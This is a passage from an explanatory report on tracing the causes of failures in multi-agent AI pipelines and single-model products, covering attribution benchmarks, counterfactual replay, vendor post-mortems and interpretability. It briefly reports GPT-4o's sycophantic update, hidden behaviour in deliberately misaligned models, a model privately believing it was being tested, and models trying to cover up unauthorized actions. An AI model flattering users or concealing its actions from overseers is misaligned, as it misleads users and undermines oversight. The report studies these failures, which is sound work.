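How often a failure has a decisive step depends on both the agent and the task. One agent's failures had a decisive step in 36.4% of cases with airline customers and 2.3% of cases with shop customers. In a newer test with telecoms customers, 87.4% of a different agent's failures had one. A benchmark's step accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless its makers also report the share of failures that have a decisive step.

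The problem is smaller in Who&When, because its labelled steps are spread more widely through the traces. Always naming the last step is right for 12% of the hand-built team's failures, and always naming the first is right for 16% of the generated teams' failures. Still, 12% is higher than the 8.8% that Zhang and colleagues reported as their best result for the hand-built team. The scores that Zheng and colleagues report for recent models are well above both baselines, so those models must be using some of the content of the traces.

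Causing failures deliberately can make labels more dependable. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) repeat the first part of a successful run exactly and then insert an error. They have made 12,326 failures this way, each with a known starting point. The method resembles the planted bugs that researchers used to test software contracts, and it has a similar weakness. An inserted error may be easier to recognise than one an agent makes itself, and an agent that slowly drifts from its task may have no single error to insert.

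For the insurer, a failure of this kind would be a pipeline that never answered the customer. The trace might show the drafting model requesting the policy repeatedly until it ran out of time. The insurer could attribute the failure to the drafting model with some confidence, but it would learn little from trying to identify the decisive request.

### Errors between agents

All of these benchmarks require the name of an agent, which is awkward when the problem lies in how two agents worked together. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) instead classified failures by type. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 types in three categories. They applied it to 1,642 traces, and a language model did most of the labelling. The experts who developed the taxonomy agreed closely on the types, so it may be easier to agree on what kind of failure occurred than on where it began.

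*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives a breakdown of the failures into three categories. The largest, at 44.2%, is system design, which includes agents that disobey the task's instructions. Misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3%. The remaining 23.5% involve checking, for example when an agent approves a wrong result or the run ends too early.

The 32.3% probably overstates how many failures happen between agents. The largest type in that category, at about 13%, is a mismatch between what an agent reasons and what it does, which can happen inside one agent. In another 7.4% of cases, the agents wandered off the task. The types that clearly depend on communication are less common. Agents failed to ask for clarification in 6.8% of cases, ignored another agent's input in 1.9% and withheld information in 0.8%.

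These last types are the ones a monolithic model would avoid, because it has no other agent to ask or ignore. They are also difficult to attribute to one component. Suppose the document reader sends the retriever the date "03/04", and the retriever takes it as 3 April when the customer meant 4 March. The reader could have written the date more clearly, and the retriever could have asked. If the interface didn't specify a date format, either supplier could reasonably blame the other.

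MAST may also be a poor guide to pipelines with several suppliers. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in each system behind MAST shared one orchestrator and one workspace, so they all worked for the same owner. Some of MAST's failure types, such as losing the conversation history, assume that the agents share a single process. Others change meaning when agents represent different parties and keep information private. In such a system, an agent that withholds a fact may be following its owner's instructions rather than making a mistake.

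### When the fault lies outside the agents

Sometimes a pipeline fails even though every agent did its job, because the task was impossible. The instructions may have been ambiguous, or the test that judged the result may have been broken. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to rule out these causes before blaming an agent, because a missing software library or an unreliable test can make correct work look wrong. It also warns that adding more automated readers of the log does not by itself make an attribution reliable.

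In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang built AutoTriage, a system that decides whether the agent or the task was at fault when a coding agent fails. Depending on the set-up, the model acting as judge reads only the trace, reads the trace and explores the files, or does both and runs the code and tests. The best set-up, GPT-5.2 Codex with full access, scored 0.833 for agreement, close to the 0.929 scored by two people, where 1 is perfect agreement. Running the code helped some models more than others.

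The weaker judges blamed the task too often and produced plausible defences of the agent instead of looking for the cause. This bias always favours the same party, so it doesn't even out over many failures as random mistakes would. In the insurer's case, the suppliers own the agents and the insurer wrote most of the instructions. If the insurer used a weak model to sort its failures, it would probably take the blame for some that its suppliers had caused, and it might rewrite instructions that weren't at fault.

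The bias could also affect training. Developers use failed tasks to teach agents what to avoid, and they try to leave out failures caused by the task. If a judge too often attributes the agent's mistakes to the task, those mistakes would be left out of the training data, and the agent would have fewer chances to learn from them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a record that keeps the automatically proposed attribution separate from the final one, which a person must sign.

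## Replaying a failed run with one step changed

Most labels in the benchmarks for reading traces are estimates of what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Counterfactual replay tests such an estimate by restoring a failed run to the moment before a suspected step, changing that step and letting the system continue. If the run now succeeds, and would not have succeeded without the change, the step passes the but-for test.

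### How a replay works

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, test corrections in a simulated back office for an online shop, where AI agents issue refunds, cancel orders, adjust stock and email customers. Each test has five stages:

1. A program starts from the original state and repeats the agent's recorded actions up to the suspected step, checking that every result matches the recording exactly.
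2. It carries out a replacement action in place of the agent's own and shows the agent the result.
3. The same agent continues alone until it finishes or runs out of steps, and an automatic check compares the outcome with what the task required.
4. The program repeats this until it has five continuations, because the agent may act differently each time.
5. As a control, it does the same again with the agent's original action at that step.

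The score, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates:

causal repair = (1/k) Σ Y(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Y(t, a)

Here t is the step, a′ is the replacement action and a is the original one. Y is 1 if a continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails, and k is the number of continuations, which is five. If all five continuations succeed after the replacement and one succeeds after the original action, the causal repair is 80 percentage points.

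Replaying the agent's original action is a necessary control because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second try. When Canale and Soulis restored runs at random steps and replayed that action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded without any correction. They had even picked failures that looked stable, where the agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and replays from its first irreversible action had succeeded at most one time in five.

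The risk of blaming a harmless step grows when a method allows several tries. *CausalFlow* (2026) treats a step as responsible if any one of several proposed replacements turns the failure into a success. If each try had a 27.7% chance of succeeding anyway, a harmless step given three tries would look responsible about 62% of the time.

Early steps are especially likely to seem at fault, because replaying one gives the agent a fresh chance at everything that follows. Suppose an agent makes its real mistake at step 5 and would avoid it in 40% of new attempts. Redoing step 2, which had nothing to do with the mistake, then seems to fix the run 40% of the time. To address this, *Causal Agent Replay* attributes the failure to the latest step at which a fresh decision still changes the outcome, a rule tested only on small artificial models. The control in ReplayRCA addresses the problem more directly,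 because the agent gets the same fresh chances whether the program replays the original action or the replacement.

### Diagnoses as hypotheses

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, turned to replay after checking some of the labels in the Who&When benchmark. They re-examined 29 cases and judged 14 of the labels uncertain, for three reasons that sometimes overlapped:

- In nine cases, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own plan and possibly its own mistake.
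- In five, the problem lay in how two agents worked together. In one, the orchestrator told a web-browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem.
- In seven, the researchers found no clear error at the labelled step.

GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the cases that Ma and colleagues considered certain but in only 7% of the uncertain ones. *AgentRx* (2026) describes another doubtful label in the same benchmark. The step labeled as the error is one where the browsing agent could not open some documents, but the agent later recovered.

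DoVer therefore treats each diagnosis as a hypothesis to test. A language model splits the trace into attempts wherever the agents made a new plan. In each attempt, it picks out a step it suspects is faulty and writes a correction, either to the orchestrator's plan or to an instruction the orchestrator gave another agent. The system then resumes the run from that step three times with the correction in place.

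A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as partly validated if the agents make clear progress but succeed in fewer than two. It counts as refuted if the agents carry out the correction in at least two runs but get little or no closer to the answer. Other hypotheses are inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the correction. The table shows the results for Magentic-One, the hand-built team from Who&When.

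| Tasks | Attempts tested | Runs that then succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web tasks from AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| Mixed questions from GAIA | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Easiest questions from GAIA | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

Corrections turned 18% to 28% of the failed attempts into successes, and the tests clearly validated or refuted about 30% to 60% of the hypotheses. With a different framework (AG2) and a set of maths problems, the success rate was 49%.

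One refuted hypothesis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The correction told it to open the file, but it had already done so, and the task still failed. In an inconclusive case from a more difficult task, the correction told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time. After Ma and colleagues gave the agent a tool for jumping to the bottom and fixed how it read PDF files, DoVer's corrections solved three cases that had been inconclusive. Those failures may have needed both corrected instructions and improved tools, although the researchers do not report testing the improved tools without the corrected instructions.

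DoVer has no control that replays an attempt without a correction, so some of its successes could be due to chance. Requiring two successes out of three helps, but an attempt with a 27.7% chance of recovering by itself would still pass about 19% of the time. Nobody measured how often these agents recover by themselves. Ma and colleagues tried two methods that ask a model to criticise and revise the final answer, and neither fixed any of 26 failures. But these methods start from the end of the run, so they do not show how often the agents would have recovered from the middle.

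### Which models can repair a failure

Canale and Soulis gave 13 models the full traces of 62 failed runs, which averaged 66 steps. The models were told that each run had failed but not why, and each had to choose one step to change and a replacement action for it. The program removed or shortened any free text in the action, which kept the model from passing advice to the agent.

The highest score was +51.3 points, for Grok 4.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 40 to 63. The lowest was +32.3, for Claude Haiku 5.5. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku's score rose to +47.4 when the researchers raised that setting. The scores therefore show that current models can often repair a failure, but not which model does it best.

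Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Changing one action can do little when a run contains several independent mistakes. The average repair was 13.4 points when the automatic check had found three or more kinds of error, compared with 73.5 when the only problems were a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email.

Always choosing the last step, which scored well on some label-based benchmarks, worked badly here. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step and +28.1 when it had to choose the last one.

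The models disagreed most about a case in which an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued the refunds and emailed the customer at step 43 of 44. The automatic check failed the run only because the email was missing or incomplete.

| Step | Replacement action | Models choosing it | Successes with the replacement | Successes with the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
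| 34 | Look up a particular order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up a different order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| 42 | Increase a refund from €2.66 to €12.26 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |
| 43 | Send a different email | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 or +80 |

Changing the email was the obvious repair, but looking up an order nine steps earlier also helped, even though the check had found nothing wrong with the refunds. The lookup may have given the agent information it needed for the email, or it may just have changed the course of the run. With only five continuations each, the difference between three successes and none could also be chance. At step 42, the agent's own action led to success three times out of five, probably because the replay gave it another chance to write the email, so the model that changed the refund spoiled a run that would often have recovered.

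A benchmark that accepted only step 43 would have marked the repairs at step 34 as wrong and given full credit to a model that chose step 43 but proposed a useless replacement. To see how much this matters, Canale and Soulis ranked the 13 models by how often they chose the step that the other models chose most often. GPT-6 Astra came first, choosing that step in 87% of the failures, but was only eighth at repairing them. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.43.

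Agreement still has some value, since repairs at the most popular step averaged 48.1 points, compared with 30.5 elsewhere. Some of the mismatch is noise, because the models' repair scores were close together. When the researchers split the failures randomly into halves and ranked the models on each, the two repair rankings had an average correlation of only 0.47. The 0.43 is therefore weak evidence that finding a mistake and repairing it are separate skills, although the refund case shows how one can happen without the other.

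### Recovery by chance

A common way to debug agents is to run the whole task again, perhaps with some feedback. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 536 failures from three agent systems, including Magentic-One. Restarting the task produced the same failure only 68% of the time. Up to three unguided restarts turned 6.9% of the failures into successes, and feedback from the system itself or from a separate critic did no better. Of 54 runs that had originally succeeded, 39 failed at least once in three restarts.

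Even when a restarted run gives the correct answer, the agents may still be making the mistake, and a test that checks only the outcome would count the run as repaired. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, and the agents never found the weather records. On one restart they correctly answered 30%, but said they had relied on general historical patterns.

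Luan and colleagues use selective replay to keep more of the original run. Their program restarts the agents but feeds them the recorded responses from models and tools until they reach the chosen step. It stops if the agents make a request that differs from the recording. Everything runs live from the chosen step onwards. This reproduced the original failure 81% of the time. The improvement over a full restart was larger when there was more to replay, but in 71% of the cases only two or three recorded events came before the chosen step.

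They then used selective replay to make one correction at a step with visible symptoms, such as an agent repeating an action that could not work. This repaired 20.2% of the failures, compared with 3.7% for a single replay from a random step without guidance. The comparison changes both the step and the guidance, so it can't show which helped. Replaying from the symptomatic step without guidance would have been a better control.

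The chance of recovery also differs between systems. Replays from random steps succeeded 3.7% of the time here and 27.7% of the time in the simulated back office. An investigator needs to measure this rate for the pipeline in question, because a rate from another system could be wrong by a factor of seven.

### Alternative repairs and joint repairs

Replaying a run with one step changed can reveal corrections that work alone, but it will always miss a repair that needs several corrections together. Li and colleagues define the minimal repair family as the full list of the smallest sets of corrections that work. The family is {{u}, {v}} if correcting either message u or message v is enough, and {{u, v}} if the run needs both corrections. A degree of responsibility summarises this information in one number per component, without listing the combinations.

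The method replays the run with one message corrected at a time, then with two corrected together, skipping any pair that contains a message whose correction fixes the run by itself. To reduce the number of replays, it uses a graph of which messages influenced which. It tests a pair only if neither message influenced the other and both feed into some later step.

In 90 artificial workflows, this method found every minimal repair family with an average of 25 replays, compared with 56 for testing every message and every pair. Replaying single messages found none of the joint repairs. But when the researchers hid a random 10% of the links in the graph, the method found the complete family in only 55% of the workflows.

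The rule about influence would make the method skip both joint repairs in the insurer's burst pipe case with the misread date, because each repair pairs the document reader with a component that uses the date it extracts. Li and colleagues included 30 such workflows, and the method correctly gave no answer for any of them.

The insurer could test every correction, both alone and in pairs. Its four components allow four single corrections and six pairs, so testing each three times would take 30 runs. A 66-step run has 2,145 pairs of steps, which would take far more runs to test. Exhaustive testing is therefore more practical for a pipeline with a few well-defined components, provided that the investigator is content to identify the component and not the step.

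### When a run cannot be restored

All these tests depend on restoring the run accurately, which needs more than a readable log. Ma and colleagues could not replay the failures published with Who&When, because the agents' messages did not contain enough information. They had to run the tasks again and save the state of the system at each step.

Recorded responses can fill some of the gaps, but they do not recreate what a tool did to the outside world. Luan and colleagues point out that if an agent placed an order before the suspected step, feeding it the recorded confirmation will not put the order back in the shop's database. External services also change. In one of their replays, Wikipedia rejected a request it had answered in the original run. The insurer could have a similar problem if the retriever's supplier had since removed last year's policy from its index. A live replay would fetch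 the current policy, and the failure would disappear even though nobody had corrected anything.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) measured how often runs could be restored in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps for messages, music and payments. They took 71 failed runs by an older agent and re-ran the recorded code without a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment or the set-up. Using the recorded settings, they reproduced the printed output, database changes and test results of 42 runs. When they also reset the random number generator before each interaction, the number rose to 68.

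Most of that gap of 26 came from printed text about when logins would expire. When Liu and Lu compared only the databases and test results, the gap shrank to four. But the printed text could still matter in a live replay, because an agent would read it and might act on it.

Two restorations can also pass every check and then behave differently. In one run, two restored versions had matching output and databases, but their random number generators had reached different positions, so the same password reset request stored different reset codes. In one version, repeated logins had also all produced the same token, so logging out cancelled it and later requests failed. In the other, each login had produced a new token, so an earlier one still worked after logout.

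Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found the same weakness in saved states of another test environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each of 24 states five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tool failures were rare and in 20 when they were more common. Saving the position of the random number generator removed every difference. An investigator who only compares copies with each other can therefore wrongly conclude that they match the original run.

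Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that anyone who claims to have found a cause by replay should report how often restored runs match the original. They note that neither DoVer nor *Causal Agent Replay* does so. It's unclear how many diagnoses this would change. The final result was the same in all 24 of their states, and both studies of restoration used fixed programs instead of live agents.

### Does a repair show who was at fault?

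Even a perfect replay shows only that changing a step would have prevented the failure. A late component can often compensate for an earlier error, so changing its output may prevent the failure even if the component did its job properly. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund would prevent the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore separates the origin of a failure, the earliest deviation that led to it, from the decisive step, whose correction would have avoided it.

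What we change also affects which component looks responsible. DoVer edits only the orchestrator's plans and instructions, so every repair it validates is to the orchestrator's messages. If a clearer instruction fixes the run, the original may have been poor, or the browsing agent may have been weak and needed unusual help.

The best step to repair depends on which model runs the rest of the task. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) took failed runs by a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in a simulated household and tested the same corrections with different models continuing from them. In one run, the best step at which to tell the agent to go to the fridge was the first for the 7B model but step 20 for the larger Qwen2.5-14B, which could already succeed from the first step without help. Across the runs they compared, the best step for the two models matched only 32% of the time. Two sets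 of replays with the 7B model matched each other 62% of the time, so chance explains some but not all of the disagreement.

The recorded mistakes were the same whichever model continued the run. If the fault were wherever a repair works best, replacing the model that ran afterwards would move the fault. This matters in practice because suppliers update their models. Liao and Liang fine-tuned the 7B model and used the new version to choose repairs for the old one. These repairs raised the old version's success rate by 55 to 60 percentage points less than repairs chosen with its own replays.

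Hindsight is another problem, because a checker that could repair a failure after being told about it might have had no good reason to intervene at the time. Canale and Soulis also had models watch the same runs live. The models had one chance to replace an irreversible action and weren't told whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol's score dropped from +45.2 to +30.6, but the other three models they compared showed no clear drop.

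Canale and Soulis reply that an operator needs to know whether a correction works, and has no reason to reject an effective repair because the failure began elsewhere. This is mostly right for debugging. The insurer might find it cheaper to have the drafting model check dates than to wait for the retriever's supplier to rebuild its index. Repairs can also improve the agent itself. When Liao and Liang trained the 7B model on repairs it had verified, its success rate from the tested positions rose from 12% to between 21% and 46%, depending on the version. The training data also included steps from its successful runs, so the repairs may not account for all of the gain.

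The reply does not help decide who should pay. If fixing a failure by changing a component proved that component was at fault, the retriever's supplier could blame the drafting model by showing that a model that checked retrieved documents more carefully would have caught the old policy. Canale and Soulis accept that a study of why agents fail needs attribution labels as well.

The insurer can avoid this by testing only replacements that a component's specification required. It could replace the retriever's output with the policy in force, run the other components as usual, and compare the letters with those from a control that keeps last year's policy. If the promise of payment disappears only with the correct policy, the retriever's breach of its specification caused the failure. The insurer can test the checker in the same way, because its specification required it to hold the letter.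 Testing changes that no specification required, such as making the drafting model flag the date, can only reveal possible improvements to the pipeline.

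## Tracing failures in a product built on a single model

To test the retriever by replay, the insurer needs an interface where it can swap one policy for another. A monolithic model has no interfaces inside it, but an investigator can sometimes learn more than that the model failed. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published post-mortems for products that most customers think of as a single model. Anthropic traced its failures to the software and hardware around the model. OpenAI's failure was in the model itself, and the company could only name the training changes it suspected.

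### Three bugs behind one model name

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. The complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback at first, but they became more frequent late in the month. Anthropic's engineers eventually found three separate bugs, which they describe in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

A request to Claude goes through several components. A router sends it to a server, which uses chips made by Amazon, Nvidia or Google. A compiler translates Anthropic's programs into instructions for those chips. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a sampler picks one.

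| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Known extent | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Requests went to servers set up for another purpose | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Corrected routing from 4 September |
| Output corruption | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Rolled back on 2 September |
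| Compiler fault | 25–26 August | The sampler sometimes lost the most probable token | Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rolled back from 4 September, then replaced the method |

The routing error sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had prepared for a coming version of Sonnet 4 that could read much longer texts. It affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made it much more common. The router also tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some users were affected more than others. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

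The output corruption was easier to recognise, because Thai characters in an English answer are plainly wrong. A faulty configuration on the servers using Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. After rolling back the change, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

The compiler fault was particularly hard to diagnose, and a repair brought it to light. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token when a user had chosen the least random output, and its engineers added a workaround. They later found that this happened because the model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. As a result, two steps could identify different tokens as the most probable. The conversion was the compiler's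 default behavior, so nothing had malfunctioned.

On 26 August, Anthropic released new sampling code that fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method returned completely wrong results with certain model configurations and batch sizes. The fault could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran just before it, or on whether debugging tools were on.

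To isolate the error, the engineers wrote a short program that reproduced it. They then applied the but-for test by running the program on an ordinary processor, changing one component and leaving everything else the same. The results were correct, which suggested that the fault was in the TPU version of the method. The engineers sent the program to the compiler engineers who had developed the algorithm, and Anthropic switched to an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

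The old workaround, a sound compiler or the exact method would each have prevented the failure, and a different organisation controlled one of these alternative repairs. Removing the workaround was also a but-for cause. Correcting the document reader's dates would have been one too, if the insurer had built its pipeline around the wrong dates. Anthropic never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 and rolled the change back there as a precaution. The rollback may have fixed some answers, but nobody can identify which ones.

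### Why the diagnosis took weeks

InfoQ (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the bugs had "different symptoms on different platforms at different rates". Sonnet 4 probably had all three bugs at once for about a week. An engineer who fixed one would still have received complaints about the others and might have concluded that the fix had failed. The company's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs on 9 September, and the post-mortem eight days later described three.

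Anthropic's own tests had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Small faults are also hard to see in a test score. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, about eight questions in a 1,000-question test will go there. Even if all eight answers were wrong, the score would fall by less than one percentage point. For a model that normally answers 80% correctly, chance alone shifts the score by more than that. Anthropic also had no good way to connect complaints to recent changes, and did not immediately link the surge on 29 August to that day's routing change.

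The conversations that went wrong would have been the best evidence. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. These limits protect users, but they also kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs. Commercial secrecy can similarly hide part of the trace in a pipeline with several suppliers, though here one company held all of it.

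Anthropic could attribute these failures because its product was itself a pipeline. Engineers could roll back or replace the router's rules, the server configuration and the sampling code separately, and none of the repairs changed the model. Customers saw only the model's name. Even Willison (2025), a programmer who writes regularly about language models, had not realized how much complexity the mixture of chips added.

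### The same model in a changed product

Anthropic published another post-mortem in April 2026, after a month of complaints about Claude Code. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, it again found three overlapping causes, this time in the product built around the model:

- From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code asked the model for medium reasoning effort by default instead of high, to shorten long waits.
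- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from any session that had once been idle for more than an hour. The deletion should have happened only once.
- From 16 to 20 April, a new instruction limited the model to 25 words between uses of its tools, and to 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more.

Anthropic could quickly rule out the model and the servers running it, and with them most of the possible explanations, because customers who sent requests directly to the model, without Claude Code, were unaffected.

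Finding the deletion bug still took more than a week. It arose from the interaction between the model's stored reasoning, Claude Code and the service that passes requests to the model. Human and automated code reviews had missed it, as had several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, one that ran only inside the company and another that suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic's staff were therefore testing a slightly different product from the one customers had, and the company now plans to have more staff use the public version.

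The engineers found the harmful instruction by removing lines from the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, and measuring the effect of each removal. Weeks of earlier testing had shown no decline, but one test in a broader set showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the instruction was harmful in combination with other changes to the prompt, in which case removing one of those might also have helped.

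The change in reasoning effort was deliberate. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse answers and much shorter waits, and the company chose the shorter waits and told users about it. It later called this the wrong trade-off. Every component had worked as specified, so the cause was a decision about what the product should deliver.

Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their ongoing complaints, and that one who appreciated the post-mortem still had doubts about it. When a product has a single developer, it is clear who has to explain a failure. But that developer also holds nearly all the evidence, so its customers can do little to check the explanation.

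### How GPT-4o became sycophantic

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to reduce the effect and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

Restoring the previous version brought back more balanced answers, so the update as a whole passes the but-for test. Changing the prompt also helped, although OpenAI had not blamed it. As with the replayed agents, a correction in one place can compensate for a fault in another.

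Deciding which part of the update was responsible is much harder, because its parts were changes to training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals might measure whether an answer is correct, safe or popular with users, and OpenAI decides how much weight each one gets. After training, the signals no longer exist as separate parts, so OpenAI can't undo one the way Anthropic could switch back a router's rules. To remove a signal's influence, it has to train the model again without that signal.

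OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated explanation. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them was a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory seemed to make the problem worse in some conversations, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

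Changes that are harmless alone can cause a failure together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores a flattering answer 10 points lower than a frank one. Adding thumbs-up data raises the flattering answer's score by 6 points, because people tend to like flattery, and another change raises it by 5. With either change alone, the flattering answer still scores 4 or 5 points lower than the frank one. With both, it scores 1 point higher, and training starts to favour flattery. Testing each change alone would not have revealed the problem, even though leaving out either one would have prevented it.

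Checking this on the real model would mean training and testing it with different combinations of the changes. Three changes have eight combinations. OpenAI had tested its changes separately before combining them, so it may already have had five of the eight (the original model, each change alone, and all three together) and would need to train only the three pairs. Ten changes would have 1,024. OpenAI doesn't report an experiment like this in either of its accounts, and it describes its explanation in the second as an early assessment.

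OpenAI was more definite about why it released the update. Its published rules for the model already discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the test scores were good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. As in the Tempe crash, it is easier to attribute the missing safeguard to the company than the behaviour to one component.

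### Looking inside the network

Some researchers try to find the cause of a failure inside the model. In circuit tracing, they break the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that seem to represent something, such as a harmful request. They trace how these features influence one another and the answer. They then strengthen or suppress a feature to see whether the answer changes, which amounts to a counterfactual replay inside the model.

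Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, applied this approach to wrong answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote 129 questions with two possible answers, and the model got all of them right. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. They found that features for detecting harm interacted with features for refusing, which reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

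This is as close as anyone has come to naming a faulty part inside a model, but Anthropic describes such updates as preliminary. The case was also unusually convenient, because the researchers had a working and a failing version of each question and could measure the failure with a single character. An investigator who has only one bad letter from an insurer has neither advantage.

The refusal feature also may not have been at fault. Perhaps it did what Anthropic's training intended, and withholding help from someone who announces a harmful purpose was right. The insurer can judge its retriever because the contract specifies what it must supply. Nobody writes a specification for a feature, so circuit tracing can show that a feature caused an answer without showing that it was wrong to do so.

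Researchers use training-data attribution to look for the cause of a failure in the examples a model learned from. The ideal test would be to remove an example, retrain the model and see whether the bad answer disappears. Doing this for every example would take far too much computation, so researchers estimate the result. They calculate how training on an example would have shifted each of the model's parameters, and how much each shift would have raised the probability of the bad answer. If these effects add up to a high total, the example is a possible cause.

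The method works well when a model has copied a false statement from a few documents. It works less well for GPT-4o's sycophancy, because any single thumbs-up among a very large number would have made almost no difference. An investigator would have to remove whole groups of training examples, and choosing those groups already requires a hypothesis about what caused the problem.

It may be more practical to study what training changed in the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, comparing each neuron (a small computing unit in the network) before and after that training. The comparison helped an automated auditor find the hidden behaviour. It can show which parts of the network are involved in a behaviour, but not which training examples caused it.

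Shone and Dunlap also studied models that developers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A retrained model can therefore give better answers while still containing the original fault.

Other tools are meant to supply the intermediate results that a single model lacks. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct that activity from the description. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it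 was being tested but its output did not mention this.

In a separate test, automated auditors with this tool could sometimes work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. But training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are true, so the researchers checked their case studies with independent methods. An insurer would need similar corroboration before using such a description against a supplier. It would also need the supplier's cooperation, since an ordinary customer cannot see a model's internal activity.

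The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have lowered their ambitions. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to understand a network's mechanisms completely, because this has proved difficult, and now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the change is a growing need to find the root causes of real incidents, including attempts by models to cover up unauthorized actions. Lindsey says that tools for translating internal activity into text already support monitoring at Anthropic, but are not reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

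### Visible reasoning as a record

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is the closest thing a single model has to a trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, calls it a unique opportunity for safety because people can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It could also help with attribution. If the insurer's model wrote "the damage happened in March, so last year's policy applies", an investigator would know to check that step.

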